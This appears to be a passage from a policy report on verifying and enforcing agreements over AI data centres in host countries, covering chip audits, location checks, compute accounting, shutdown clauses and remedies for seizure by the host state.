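The inspector also has to choose individual chips, although it would be quicker to check whole racks. Four racks of 72 hold 288 chips, nearly the same number. But if the missing 350 chips came from five racks out of 486, four racks chosen at random would include any of those five only about 4% of the time.

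The calculation fails if the host or the owner chooses the sample, because they can leave out every missing chip. The inspector could then check 3,000 chips instead of 300 and still find nothing wrong. Two weeks' warning would also let the owner bring the missing chips back from another building and take them away again after the visit. The inspector should therefore reveal the sample only on arrival, and nobody should move hardware until the count is finished.

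A chip's serial number is hard to read when the chip sits under a cooling plate in a running rack. An inspector could instead send the chip a random number and have it sign the number with a secret key stored inside it, a test that a copied label would not pass.

A chip missing from the inspectors' count may have failed or been sent for repair rather than stolen. The agreement should require the operator to record each removal when it happens, so that the operator cannot invent an explanation during the visit. Even if all 35,000 chips are present, they could all be running workloads for a forbidden customer.

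### Checking location from a distance

Inspectors can check a chip's location remotely between visits. A trusted server sends a signal to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after one millisecond, the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. A cheat can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot speed up the signal to make it seem closer.

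In practice, cables do not run straight and network equipment adds delay. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, assesses how well such methods work and whether they justify their cost. CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to show that a chip in Abu Dhabi has not gone to China, but it cannot show which building a chip is in. It might not even show whether a chip is in Bahrain or Saudi Arabia, since the causeway between them is only 25 kilometres long.

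*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies the chip's secret key as the main weakness. If someone extracts the key, another device near the server can answer in the chip's place. The paper assumes the cheater may be a well-resourced government, which is reasonable for a site on that government's own territory. Its low-tech alternative, having inspectors count the chips and install cameras, could start immediately but requires access to the building.

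False alarms are another problem. Dunlap, a former senior BIS agent, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that location tracking would produce many "false positives", each of which BIS would have to investigate. He preferred better paperwork and more end-use checks. If software wrongly flagged just 0.1% of the hypothetical site's chips each day, it would produce 35 alarms a day, too many for 25 officers to follow up in person. An agreement could let the operator answer most alarms remotely and reserve visits for chips that still don't respond or that repeatedly fail the test.

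Nvidia already has a working tool, Fleet Intelligence, that estimates where its chips are from server data and signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool at non-American "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The tool covers over 100,000 GPUs, about three times the number at the invented site. Nvidia also visits customers to check that its products have not moved.

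The requirement has large gaps. Nvidia gave no start date, and the invented site's operator would not have to use the tool because the operator is an American company. Nvidia also earns money from the customers it is checking and can change its own policy. But buyers may accept the tool readily if it helps them get chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that an executive at an American reseller with a business in Malaysia said his company would adopt the tool for that reason, although he worried that the wider American rules were delaying honest customers.

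### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering making location checks compulsory. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the legislative tracker wtfvote.us (*Chip Security Act*). Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the bill had gained urgency a week earlier, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

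The bill was still not law on 3 December 2026. In July, sources expected the Senate to add it to the annual defence bill (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). A Brookings fellow told Marketplace that this would make it hard for the president to veto (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). An advocate for the chip bills estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of their measures would pass.

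Chipmakers have disagreed, at least in public, about whether the checks are possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could carry out the checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account, although Fleet Intelligence supports it.

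The Act may require less than its supporters hope. A July 2025 draft, House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists several acceptable methods:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic certificates from an American-headquartered company that it still has all the chips and keeps secure control of them
- signals between the chips and a trusted server

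The American operator of the hypothetical site might be able to satisfy such a law by certifying its own chips, with no outside inspection. An audit would still need the host's consent, because an American statute cannot authorize entry to a site in another country. An amendment from August 2025 would require location verification before companies export a chip or transfer it within a foreign country, according to the House Rules Committee (2025). It would not cover chips already running abroad unless they were transferred. Congress may still change these details, but all of these methods can only show where the chips are, not what workloads they run.

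Hosts may also fear that a tracking feature could turn off their chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill of the same name, says that the bill forbids kill switches. But the text it quotes only bars anyone from interpreting the bill as requiring them. A host that wants kill switches banned should put the ban in its own agreement.

### Finding out who is using the chips

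Inspectors trying to identify the real customers need the operator's records more than its machines. The November 2026 rule already requires data centres to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by people in China or other arms-embargoed countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. An auditor can check these investigations by choosing accounts at random, tracing their owners and comparing the name on the contract with the source of the payments.

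The auditor should sample large accounts at a higher rate, because one customer may use more computing than a thousand others. It should also check whether several small accounts have the same owner. Even then, a carefully set up front company may have records that look legitimate in every register. Intelligence agencies or a former employee may be more likely to expose it than an audit.

### Finding out what the chips are computing

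Attestation is hardware-signed evidence of what a machine is running. When the machine starts, it calculates a fingerprint of its software and signs it with a key the manufacturer placed in the hardware. An inspector anywhere can compare the fingerprint with an approved version. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips already support attestation, and Fleet Intelligence uses cryptography to check the integrity of GPUs.

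A matching fingerprint shows that the approved software is running, but the same training software can produce a translation model or a weapons-design model, depending on the data. The signature is also only as reliable as the hardware that produces it. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment. They extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD processors and used them to defeat Nvidia's protections as well. At the hypothetical site, a host-state company owns the building, so cameras and seals would have to protect the signing hardware.

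Auditors could learn more from usage logs. Belfield suggests that auditors of the largest data centres receive detailed, anonymised reports of how customers use the chips, and describes a way to check these reports. The auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. If a chip logged as idle does not respond in time, it may be running an undeclared job.

Scher and Thiergart extend this into "compute accounting", in which the data centre proves what its chips did most of the time, then shows that too few hours remain for a forbidden job. At the processor speed assumed for the frontier-training clause, a run that reaches the 10²⁶ threshold takes about 28 million chip-hours. The 35,000 processors provide about 307 million chip-hours a year. If inspectors verify 90% of those hours, the remaining 31 million are enough to hide the run. Inspectors would have to verify at least 91%,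 and more if the developer also used another site.

Inspectors could verify an entry by repeating a sample of the declared work and checking whether they get the same result. Neither side wants the other to copy its data or models, so this would have to happen in a data centre that both trust. Another proposal limits how fast data can move between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with the rest of the site. The group could still run models for users, but it could not be used efficiently in a large training run. This limit would be useless at a site that has permission to train, but it is probably the more practical option for a site meant only to serve users, because it needs only small changes to existing equipment and no access to the customer's code.

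Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the methods they studied needed years of research. Nvidia has since put location checks into commercial use, but methods for checking what the chips are computing are less developed. For now, inspectors would have to rely heavily on logs, interviews and company whistleblowers. The host can also compare the logs with the site's electricity use, which would reveal if busy chips had been logged as idle.

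### The clauses that decide whether inspection works

#### Notice

The IAEA's 24 hours' notice is a sensible maximum for routine visits. A full rack weighs more than a tonne and needs liquid cooling, so an owner would struggle to return five missing racks and restart them in a day. Logs are easier to alter than racks are to move, so the operator should send a sealed copy to both governments every day, before anyone knows which days an inspector will choose to check.

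#### Entry

The host has to consent before the first visit, and that consent has to cover all later ones. It should include visas, access to the computer halls and account records, and private interviews with staff. Both states also need to require the companies that own and run the site to admit inspectors. If the host has promised that its officials will not enter the site, the agreement must say that inspectors still may.

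#### Who employs the inspectors

An auditor that the operator hires and pays has a reason to keep its client happy. Home-state officials are more independent of the operator, but the host may suspect them of spying. In 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence services had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The two governments could instead choose an auditor together and pay it from a fee on the site. Each could reject particular inspectors, as states can with the IAEA, but only a fixed number of times, so that it could not block inspection by rejecting everyone.

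#### Trade secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial model. A state facing a short-notice inspection may cover sensitive equipment, remove confidential papers and log off computers. It may also ask inspectors to pick a set number of rooms at random instead of seeing them all. Random choice would suit a data centre well, but logging off the computers would hide much of the evidence. A better rule would let inspectors read logs on a machine that stays in the building. They could see customers' names, but not customers' data or model weights, and could take away their conclusions and signed records of the checks.

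#### Refusal

In its November warning to countries that tolerate evasion, BIS also said only that it would "consider" import restrictions and new licence requirements. This leaves room for diplomacy, but it also lets a host bet that Washington will have other priorities.

A clause that takes effect automatically would remove some of that doubt. For instance, if inspectors have not entered the site within 72 hours of a valid request, chip deliveries would stop and the operator could not open new accounts. Deliveries and new accounts would resume when the inspection is complete. A shared record of the request and the time of entry would mean the two governments do not have to agree on whether a refusal happened. Emergencies such as a fire or an air raid would pause the 72-hour deadline, but the host should have to allow remote checks in the meantime.

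Even this clause would not bind the home state against its will, since a later administration could restart deliveries, though it would have to do so openly. The United States could make the duty harder to waive by putting it in a statute.

### One-sided or joint inspection

A host government may object that American officials would inspect chips in its country while its own officials would have no right to visit data centres in Texas. Inspectors could also learn about its ministries' computing and its companies' customers. The objection is fair, and asking the host to trust the United States does not adequately answer it.

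In 1991 Argentina and Brazil created a joint agency, ABACC, through which each country's inspectors visit the other's nuclear sites. The IAEA also carries out its own inspections, so the two countries cannot simply agree to overlook each other's breaches.

A host of AI data centres cannot copy this exactly, because all the chips are on its territory, but it can still be an inspector. At the invented site, each team could include people from both states, who would see the same evidence and either sign the same report or record their disagreement. They would check the home state's concerns, such as missing chips and Chinese customers, and the host's, such as undeclared military work and whether its universities get the computing reserved for them.

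Either state should be able to start an inspection alone. If both had to agree, the host could withhold consent to protect a local owner, and the home state could do the same for an American developer. Joint teams also make leaks more likely, since a host-state inspector could warn the owner before a visit. To limit that risk, the inspector who starts the visit could keep the sample secret and tell colleagues the destination only when the 24-hour notice begins.

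## Shutting the site down

If inspectors find a forbidden job running at a data centre, someone has to be able to stop it. "Shutting down" can mean stopping one job, locking out one customer, disabling the whole site or taking the chips away.

| Action | Who can do it | How fast | Can the host state block or reverse it? | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a workload | Operator or customer | Seconds to minutes | It can block a remote command by cutting the network link. Anyone who still has access can restart the job | The chips, the data and the customer's account |
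| Locking out a user | Operator | Minutes, once it has decided | Its courts can order the operator to restore access | The user's data, and service to everyone else |
| Disabling the site | Host state, through power or network links; operator, by remote command | Minutes to days | It can reverse its own cut, and may be able to restart machines that the operator has stopped | Working chips, unless they have built-in disabling |
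| Recovering the hardware | Owner or home state, with the host state's help | Weeks to months | Yes, by refusing entry or permission to export | An empty building, and any weights that someone has copied |

### The operator's account controls

The operator decides who can log in, so it can suspend an account from another country. IFP, an American think tank, wants the United States to favour American-operated cloud services over direct chip sales in countries that are not close allies, partly because the operator can revoke access. It argues that a direct sale gives up all control once the hardware is exported. That somewhat overstates the loss, since the buyer still needs software updates and spare parts, but withholding those takes much longer to have an effect than suspending an account.

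In July 2025, Microsoft used its account controls to suspend services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. The European Union had imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July, and Microsoft acted within ten days. The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reports that Nayara sued, complaining that it could not reach its own data despite having paid for its licences in full. Its staff lost Outlook and Teams, and the company turned to an Indian e-mail provider, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*.

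Microsoft restored everything by 30 July, just before the court was due to hear the case, according to Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025). WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025) quotes Nayara crediting the court's "prompt intervention". The lawsuit probably pressured Microsoft, which has a large business in India to protect. But because Microsoft restored service before the hearing, the case doesn't show whether an Indian court could have forced an unwilling company to reconnect a customer.

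The sanctions came from the EU, which was neither Nayara's government nor Microsoft's. An agreement between a host state and a home state would not prevent a similar cut-off unless it also specified how the operator should respond to a third government's sanctions.

Two months later, Microsoft disabled some of an Israeli military unit's subscriptions, including storage and AI services. The Guardian had reported on 6 August 2025 that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report. Microsoft's terms of service forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

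Microsoft relied on its own business records, such as financial statements and messages, without opening the unit's files. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information the company could not access. An operator can therefore act on suspected misuse without reading its customers' data, but it may need a whistleblower or a journalist to tell it where to look.

Microsoft disabled the services about seven weeks after The Guardian's article, before it had finished its review. The unit appears to have moved the data out of the Dutch data centre within days of the article, and it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to a Guardian report reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. A company can stop a user from using its own computers, but the user may be able to continue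 the activity on another company's.

### Withholding software, spares and new chips

A supplier can also stop sending software updates, replacement parts and new chips. Installed chips keep working with the software they already have, so the effect is gradual. Some commercial software stops working sooner because the supplier has to renew its licence.

The United States tried a comparable cut-off with India's Tarapur nuclear plant. American companies had built the plant's reactors, and the United States supplied their uranium fuel. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Congress tightened the rules on nuclear exports, and American supplies to India ended after 1980. France then supplied the fuel, followed by China and later Russia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. Advanced AI chips have fewer makers than reactor fuel, so a host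 would find embargoed chips harder to replace, but the embargo's effect would still depend on the host's other suppliers.

In *Bribes for Nuclear Deal*, the Indian commentator Brahma Chellaney says the United States also withheld safety-related parts, and that this contributed to operating and safety problems at Tarapur. At a data centre, the equivalent would be parts for suppressing fires or dealing with coolant leaks. Withholding these would endanger local workers without doing much to stop the computing.

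### The host's power and network links

The host state has the simplest way to shut down the whole site at once, because it can cut off the electricity the site draws from its grid. Turkey cut the electricity to Incirlik air base during the attempted coup of July 2016. More than 2,000 American personnel were there, and some of their aircraft were over Turkey, Iraq and Syria at the time. Generators soon got the control tower working again, according to officers quoted in *Interviews Reveal Chaos at Incirlik on Night of Coup Attempt in Turkey* (2016).

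Turkey also closed its airspace to military aircraft, which halted American flights against the Islamic State group (*Turkey Cuts Power to Incirlik Air Base, Suspends Military Flights*, 2016). It reopened the airspace on 17 July, and flights resumed while the base was still running on its own power (Cook, 2016, *Pentagon press secretary comments on situations in Turkey*). Grid power returned on 22 July, about six days after the cut, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Power Back at Incirlik, Life Returns to Normal*, though the base's own news service called it an eight-day outage. A military spokesman described the effect on operations as "exceedingly minimal".

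The airspace closure was shorter than the power cut but did more to stop the Americans' work, because the base could generate its own electricity but still needed Turkish airspace. It also could not have relied on generators forever. Power Magazine's *Turmoil in Turkey Cuts Power to U.S. Military Base* noted that flying in fuel indefinitely would be complicated and that American officials were planning for a possible move.

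A data centre would struggle far sooner. The invented site draws about 78 megawatts. If its generators burn a typical 0.27 litres of diesel per kilowatt-hour, they need about half a million litres a day. That is about 14 large road tankers, which the host's police can stop at the gate.

Without its network link, a data centre cannot serve remote customers, even if its generators keep it powered. But cutting the link may not stop a training job whose data is already inside, and it would also stop the operator from sending commands and inspectors from making remote checks. A host that wants to stop the computing should cut the power as well, preferably after giving the operator time to save its customers' work.

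### Built-in disabling

A chip maker could design processors that stop working on a remote command, or that stop unless they receive a new electronic permission every few weeks. Either design would limit what a host could do with chips it had seized.

Scher and Thiergart describe a more flexible option, a secure processor beside the AI chip that can restrict which other chips the AI chip exchanges data with. An enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and add it to existing chips. In principle, such a device could prevent a large training run while still letting operators use the same chips to answer users' questions.

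Built-in disabling does not depend on the host's cooperation after a takeover, whereas all the other controls over working chips either need that cooperation or take too long. It could also deter a takeover, since a government has less reason to seize hardware that will soon be useless.

Nvidia publicly rejected the idea in 2025. An American lawmaker had proposed location checks and limits on starting up smuggled chips, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*. China's internet regulator had meanwhile demanded documents about an alleged "backdoor" in Nvidia's H20 chip, which the company designed for China, as CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denied that its chips had any such feature and made several objections to adding one:

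- Hackers could take over the control, and one flaw could then disable a great many machines.
- Hospitals, air-traffic systems and other essential services use its processors.
- A fault in hardware is permanent, while a company can correct software.
- Buyers would lose trust in American technology.

Nvidia compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It also cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to read the messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip. Nvidia prefers monitoring software that runs with the user's knowledge and consent.

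Nvidia has a commercial reason to object to shutdown controls, since customers may not want chips that a foreign government can turn off. Some of its objections apply mainly to secret controls, or to putting controls in every chip it sells. A disclosed control in data-centre chips only would avoid those problems, but a single flaw could still disable many machines. At the invented site, a stolen signing key might let an attacker stop all 35,000 processors.

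The software Nvidia recommends instead would not help after a takeover, because a hostile occupant can withdraw consent to it. Governments have to choose between a control built into the chips, which might fail dangerously in peacetime, and having no direct control over captured chips. A built-in control is reasonable only for large sites where losing control would be very serious, and only after independent tests. Existing agreements should not rely on one, since Nvidia says its chips have no such feature.

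### Demanding the hardware back

American nuclear cooperation agreements show how a supplier can reserve a right to recover equipment. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires such an agreement before the United States exports reactors or significant amounts of nuclear fuel. With few exceptions, an agreement with a non-nuclear-weapon state must let the United States demand its exports back if that state tests a nuclear device or ends its agreement on international inspections (Kerr and Nikitin, *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, 2026). The United States still uses this model, and signed a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia in July 2026 (U.S. Department of Energy, *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, 2026).

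The UAE accepted broader terms in 2009. Its agreement, reproduced in U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009), bans it from enriching uranium or reprocessing used fuel on its territory. The main terms on breach are:

- Triggers (Article 13): Either state can act if the other materially violates the rules on storage, transfer, enrichment, security, peaceful use or inspection. The United States can also act if the UAE tests a nuclear device.
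- Remedies (Article 13): The state that has not broken the rules can stop cooperating, require the return of what it supplied, and end the agreement with 90 days' written notice.
- Repair (Article 13): If the breach was not deliberate and the other state can correct it, the first state must try to allow a reasonable time for this.
- Payment (Article 13): A state that takes equipment back must pay its fair market value promptly after removing it.
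- Disputes (Article 15): The two states negotiate, or use another peaceful method that both accept.
- Survival (Article 17): The main controls and the right of return continue after the agreement ends, for as long as relevant material or equipment remains.

The last term would suit AI chips well, because a host that left the agreement would still be bound by the rules on chips it already had. India negotiated a weaker version. The Carnegie Endowment's *Issues in US-India Nuclear Cooperation* points out that under India's agreement, a state can invoke the right of return only during the one-year notice period before termination. It also quotes an American official, Nicholas Burns, as saying that using the right was "a choice; it is not automatic".

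Even under the UAE version, a return depends on the UAE's cooperation at a time when the two states would probably be in dispute. A separate minute says that they "shall make appropriate implementing arrangements" for a return. The UAE would have to let specialists in, help them remove heavy or radioactive equipment, and allow the shipment to leave. If it refused, an arbitrator could rule only if both states had agreed to use one. Article 13 would still give the United States a legal reason to stop supplying the UAE, but according to the Arms Control Association, critics noted that the agreement does not bind other suppliers such as France.

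To return the chips from the hypothetical site, workers would have to drain, disconnect and pack about 486 racks, each weighing over a tonne. The home state could do this only with the host's permission or by sending an army. The chips also belong to a host-state company, so the host would need a law that let it override the owner's property rights. To make refusal less attractive, the home state could deposit the payment beforehand with a neutral bank, which would release it when the chips left the country. The host would then know that the money was available.

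### A takeover of the invented site

Suppose the host state's soldiers enter the site and order the local technicians to keep the machines running. The table assumes that the chips have no built-in disabling mechanism and that 6% of them fail each year.

| | First hour | First week | First year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access | The operator can lock accounts and stop jobs if the link is working | The host or the operator has probably cut it | None |
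| Weights on site | Unreadable if encrypted, once the machines stop and the operator withdraws the keys | Copies may have left the building if the operator acted too late | A stolen copy still works but falls behind newer models |
| Working chips | 35,000 | Nearly all | About 32,900 |
| Spare parts | Stock on site | Stock on site | Little or none, unless another supplier helps |

Speed matters most in the first hour. Encryption protects stored weights, but a machine running the model has to hold them in usable form, so the operator has to stop the machines as well as withdraw the keys. If the host has already cut the network link, the command will not arrive, so the machines should stop by themselves after losing contact for a set time, perhaps 30 minutes. An ordinary cable fault could then interrupt customers' work, which is a good reason to give the site several independent links.

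During the first week, the developer can move its customers to other data centres, although it may lose some of the roughly $45 million that the site would have earned. The host has the building, the electricity and technicians who understand the cooling. It may lack people who can organise large computing jobs, but if it has them, it can try to run other models on the chips.

The home state can stop deliveries of spare parts at once, but the shortage would take effect slowly. Lack of a replacement pump or network switch might disable a whole rack before its chips failed. Even so, at the processor speed assumed earlier, the site could complete about ten training runs at the 10²⁶ threshold within a year if the host found the staff, software and data. A government that feared even one such run could not rely on parts wearing out.

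The operator can protect the weights fairly well if it acts within minutes, but it has almost no way to stop a determined host from using the chips. A developer should keep on site only the weights it needs there.

### A draft shutdown clause

An agreement should scale the response to the severity of the breach, so that the two states do not have to choose between ignoring a violation and closing the site.

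| Trigger | Response | Who decides | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer breaks the rules on use | Stop the job and suspend the customer | Operator, or the joint committee if the operator does not act | None |
| Undeclared frontier training or combat support | Stop the job | Either state | None |
| A serious breach that continues after a warning, such as repeated removal of chips | Disable the site, except for protected services | Either state, subject to review by a panel | 7 days |
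| Armed entry or seizure of the control room | Withdraw the keys and stop the machines | Operator's head office | None |
| A proven, deliberate breach that ends the agreement | Return the chips for payment | Home state, after the panel confirms the breach | 90 days |

#### Notice and appeal

Customers who have done nothing wrong need time to copy their data, and Nayara did not get that time. But a suspect given advance notice can move the evidence, as the Israeli unit apparently moved its data. The clause should therefore let the operator freeze a suspect's account without warning while other customers keep access to their files.

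The two states could appoint a three-member panel when the agreement begins. Under Estonia's treaty with Luxembourg, filling a panel's seats could take over three months, and by then the dispute might no longer matter. If the panel has not ruled within the seven days, the shutdown could go ahead but expire after 14 days unless the panel approves it. Two weeks offline would cost the invented site over $90 million in revenue, so a state that orders an unjustified shutdown should pay for the loss.

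A 2010 arrangement between the United States and India on reprocessing nuclear fuel offers a precedent for compensation. The United States may have to compensate India if it suspends its consent for more than six months, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Six months would be far too long for a data centre. The panel could not physically make the home state restore service, because the operator has to obey its own government. A deposit that the panel could award to the other side would give the panel's ruling some force.

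#### Protected civilian services

The host should list in advance the hospitals, payment systems and emergency services that rely on the site. If the clause reserved 5% of the processors for them during a shutdown, 1,750 chips, or about 25 racks, would stay on. Those chips alone would take almost two years to reach the threshold for a frontier model, so the exception would leave little room for dangerous training. The services should also have a tested backup elsewhere, because a fire or a missile could close the site without notice. Parts for fire safety, cooling leaks and electrical protection should be exempt from any embargo.

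#### Proof that the site is off

Remote checks such as attestation work only when a chip is on. If a chip does not reply, it may be off, or someone may have disconnected it from the inspectors' network and kept it working, so inspectors need to visit the site. Besides counting chips and installing cameras, they could seal the switches that power each row of racks and put meters on the grid connection and the generators. With only the protected services running, the site should draw about 4 megawatts instead of 78. A reading well above 4 megawatts would show that other machines were on.

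The two states should rehearse a shutdown before a crisis. The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026) recommends holding joint exercises covering sanctions, economic coercion and armed conflict, and agreeing beforehand who has authority. A yearly test on a few racks would reveal missing passwords or faulty backups without interrupting most customers.

### Hosts' fear of coercion

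A host government may reasonably worry that the home state will threaten its hospitals or banks to win an unrelated argument over trade. Nayara, whose refinery is in India, lost its e-mail because of a dispute between Europe and Russia. IFP acknowledges that many countries may see long-term American AI partnerships as coercive, and that some have good reason to balance Washington against Beijing.

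Even without a shutdown clause in the agreement, the home state could order its operator to stop through sanctions or export law, and the host could cut the electricity. A clause can at least limit the permitted reasons for a shutdown. In its 2009 nuclear agreement with the UAE, the United States promised not to seek commercial advantage by withholding certain consents. An agreement on compute could apply the same rule to shutdowns and expressly exclude trade disputes, votes at the United Nations and delays in promised investments as grounds.

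The host also needs some protection that does not depend on the home state's good faith. It can keep copies of essential data outside the operator's control and make sure its most important services can run on another company's computers. This reduces the harm a threat could do and costs far less than duplicating the whole site.

The hardest question is whether the host should have to approve a shutdown. Requiring its approval would let it block a shutdown after a takeover, but without that requirement the home state could misuse the power. The two states could divide the power according to the harm at stake. The home state could stop frontier training and lock the model weights by itself, but would need the host's consent to interrupt the protected civilian services.

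## Seizure by the host state and the remedies for it

A shutdown clause can require a host state to return the chips, but a government that wants to keep them can refuse. International law generally permits a state to take foreign-owned property, which is called expropriation, if it acts for a public purpose, follows due process, does not discriminate and pays compensation. Most disputes are therefore about money, and the state keeps the property in the meantime.

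### Direct and indirect expropriation

In a direct expropriation, the state takes legal title to the property or physically seizes it. An expropriation is indirect if the investor keeps title but the state's measures destroy most of the property's value. For a data centre, officials could refuse to renew an essential permit, restrict the grid connection or press the owner to sell to a local company. Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout*, a law-firm marketing note, predicts that indirect interference will be more common than nationalisation.

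After protests against the Santa Ana silver project in Peru, the government revoked the decree on which the project depended. In 2017 a tribunal found that the revocation was an indirect expropriation of the Canadian company Bear Creek's investment.

Regulation can cost an investor money without being expropriation, and tribunals may accept measures that apply to everyone and serve a genuine public purpose. Treaties also often contain security exceptions, some of which let the state judge for itself whether its security requires the measure. A host that seized AI chips would probably invoke such an exception if the treaty contained one, since governments increasingly treat computing capacity as a strategic asset.

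### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described the obsolescing bargain, in which the host gains bargaining power once an investor has built. He drew largely on mining and oil. A company can't move a working mine, and local staff learn to run it, so the government can demand a larger share or take the mine over.

A data centre's land, building and substation fit this pattern well. Quinn Emanuel adds that the site depends on local permits, water and power prices, which the host can change later.

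The chips fit this pattern much less well, because they age quickly and the host needs foreign replacements. The host therefore has most to gain from a seizure just after a large delivery, and that gain shrinks until the next delivery.

### Which treaties protect American investors in the Gulf

In an investment treaty, states promise to protect one another's investors. Most of these treaties let an investor bring a claim against the host state without help from the investor's own government. They typically require compensation for expropriation, "fair and equitable treatment", and treatment no worse than local companies receive. At least 2,608 treaties with such investment provisions were in force at the end of 2023, according to UN figures that Quinn Emanuel cites.

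The United States has had a bilateral investment treaty with Bahrain since 2001 but has none with the UAE or Saudi Arabia, where companies plan much larger AI sites. If Americans become shareholders in G42, as Emirati officials have promised, they would therefore have no US-UAE investment treaty under which to bring a claim.

An American company has two main ways to fill this gap. The first is to invest through a subsidiary in a country that has an investment treaty with the host, such as Britain, which signed one with the UAE in 1992. But some treaties exclude subsidiaries that do no real business in the country where they are based, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel warns that a tribunal may reject a structure that the investor set up after it could foresee the dispute.

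The company can also negotiate an arbitration clause in a contract with the host government. All three Gulf states belong to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), the World Bank body that administers many of these cases, but membership alone does not commit a state to arbitrate a particular dispute. Saudi Arabia told ICSID that it reserved the right not to submit disputes about oil or "acts of sovereignty". The company's contract should therefore cover seizure expressly.

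The local company that owns the chips at the hypothetical site normally could not bring an investment treaty claim against its own government. The foreign operator and developer could claim only for their own investments, such as contract rights, and only if the treaty covers them.

### Stabilisation clauses and insurance

In a stabilisation clause, the host promises not to apply later changes in the law to a particular project, or to compensate the investor if it does. The clause makes a claim against the host easier to win, because the investor can point to a specific promise, but it does not physically or politically prevent a later government from changing the law.

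A data centre's investors should get any promise on power or taxes into a contract that names the site, as Spain's renewable energy disputes show. A 2007 Spanish decree promised fixed electricity prices for the life of solar plants and other installations, and attracted an estimated €13 billion of foreign investment. Between 2010 and 2014, Spain replaced those prices with lower regulated returns. Investors brought more than 50 claims and won most of those that tribunals decided. According to Quinn Emanuel, investors who had relied only on general legislation had weaker cases than those with promises about a named facility.

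Political-risk insurance pays an investor after specified events, which can include expropriation, political violence or a ban on taking money out of the country. Private insurers and the World Bank's Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency sell it. Policies usually have a payment limit and a waiting period, and the insurer can take over the investor's claim after paying. A government may hesitate to seize a project insured by the World Bank, because it may want the bank's help later. Otherwise, insurance mostly moves the loss from the investor to the insurer and leaves the host in control of the site.

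### Why the remedy is usually money

Tribunals usually order compensation and seldom tell a state to restore a permit or repeal a law. Enforcement rules also favor compensation. Under the ICSID Convention, courts in member states must enforce an award's financial obligations as they would a final domestic judgment, but they have no equivalent duty to enforce an order to hand back a building.

Compensation can also come too late to help with oversight. Germany decided in 2011 to phase out nuclear power faster, and the Swedish company Vattenfall claimed €4.3 billion for the early closure of two plants. The parties settled for €1.425 billion in 2021. If compensation for a seized data centre also took ten years, its chips would be obsolete by the time the host paid, and the host would have been able to use them until then.

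States usually pay damages awards. A 2024 ICSID study found that about 90% of those with a known outcome ended in voluntary compliance or a settlement. But that figure leaves out awards whose outcome is unknown, and an investor may accept less than the full sum in a settlement. Spain's unpaid awards rose from 8 to 15 in one year, according to a 2023 compliance study that Quinn Emanuel cites.

If a state refuses to pay an award, the investor can ask courts in other countries to seize the state's property there. Courts generally allow this for property the state uses for business, but not for property with a governmental purpose, such as an embassy. Franz Sedelmayer, a German investor, spent over a decade pursuing Russian property this way and recovered only part of his award. Gulf states have large commercial investments abroad, which should make an award easier to collect, although courts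 may treat a sovereign wealth fund as legally separate from its government.

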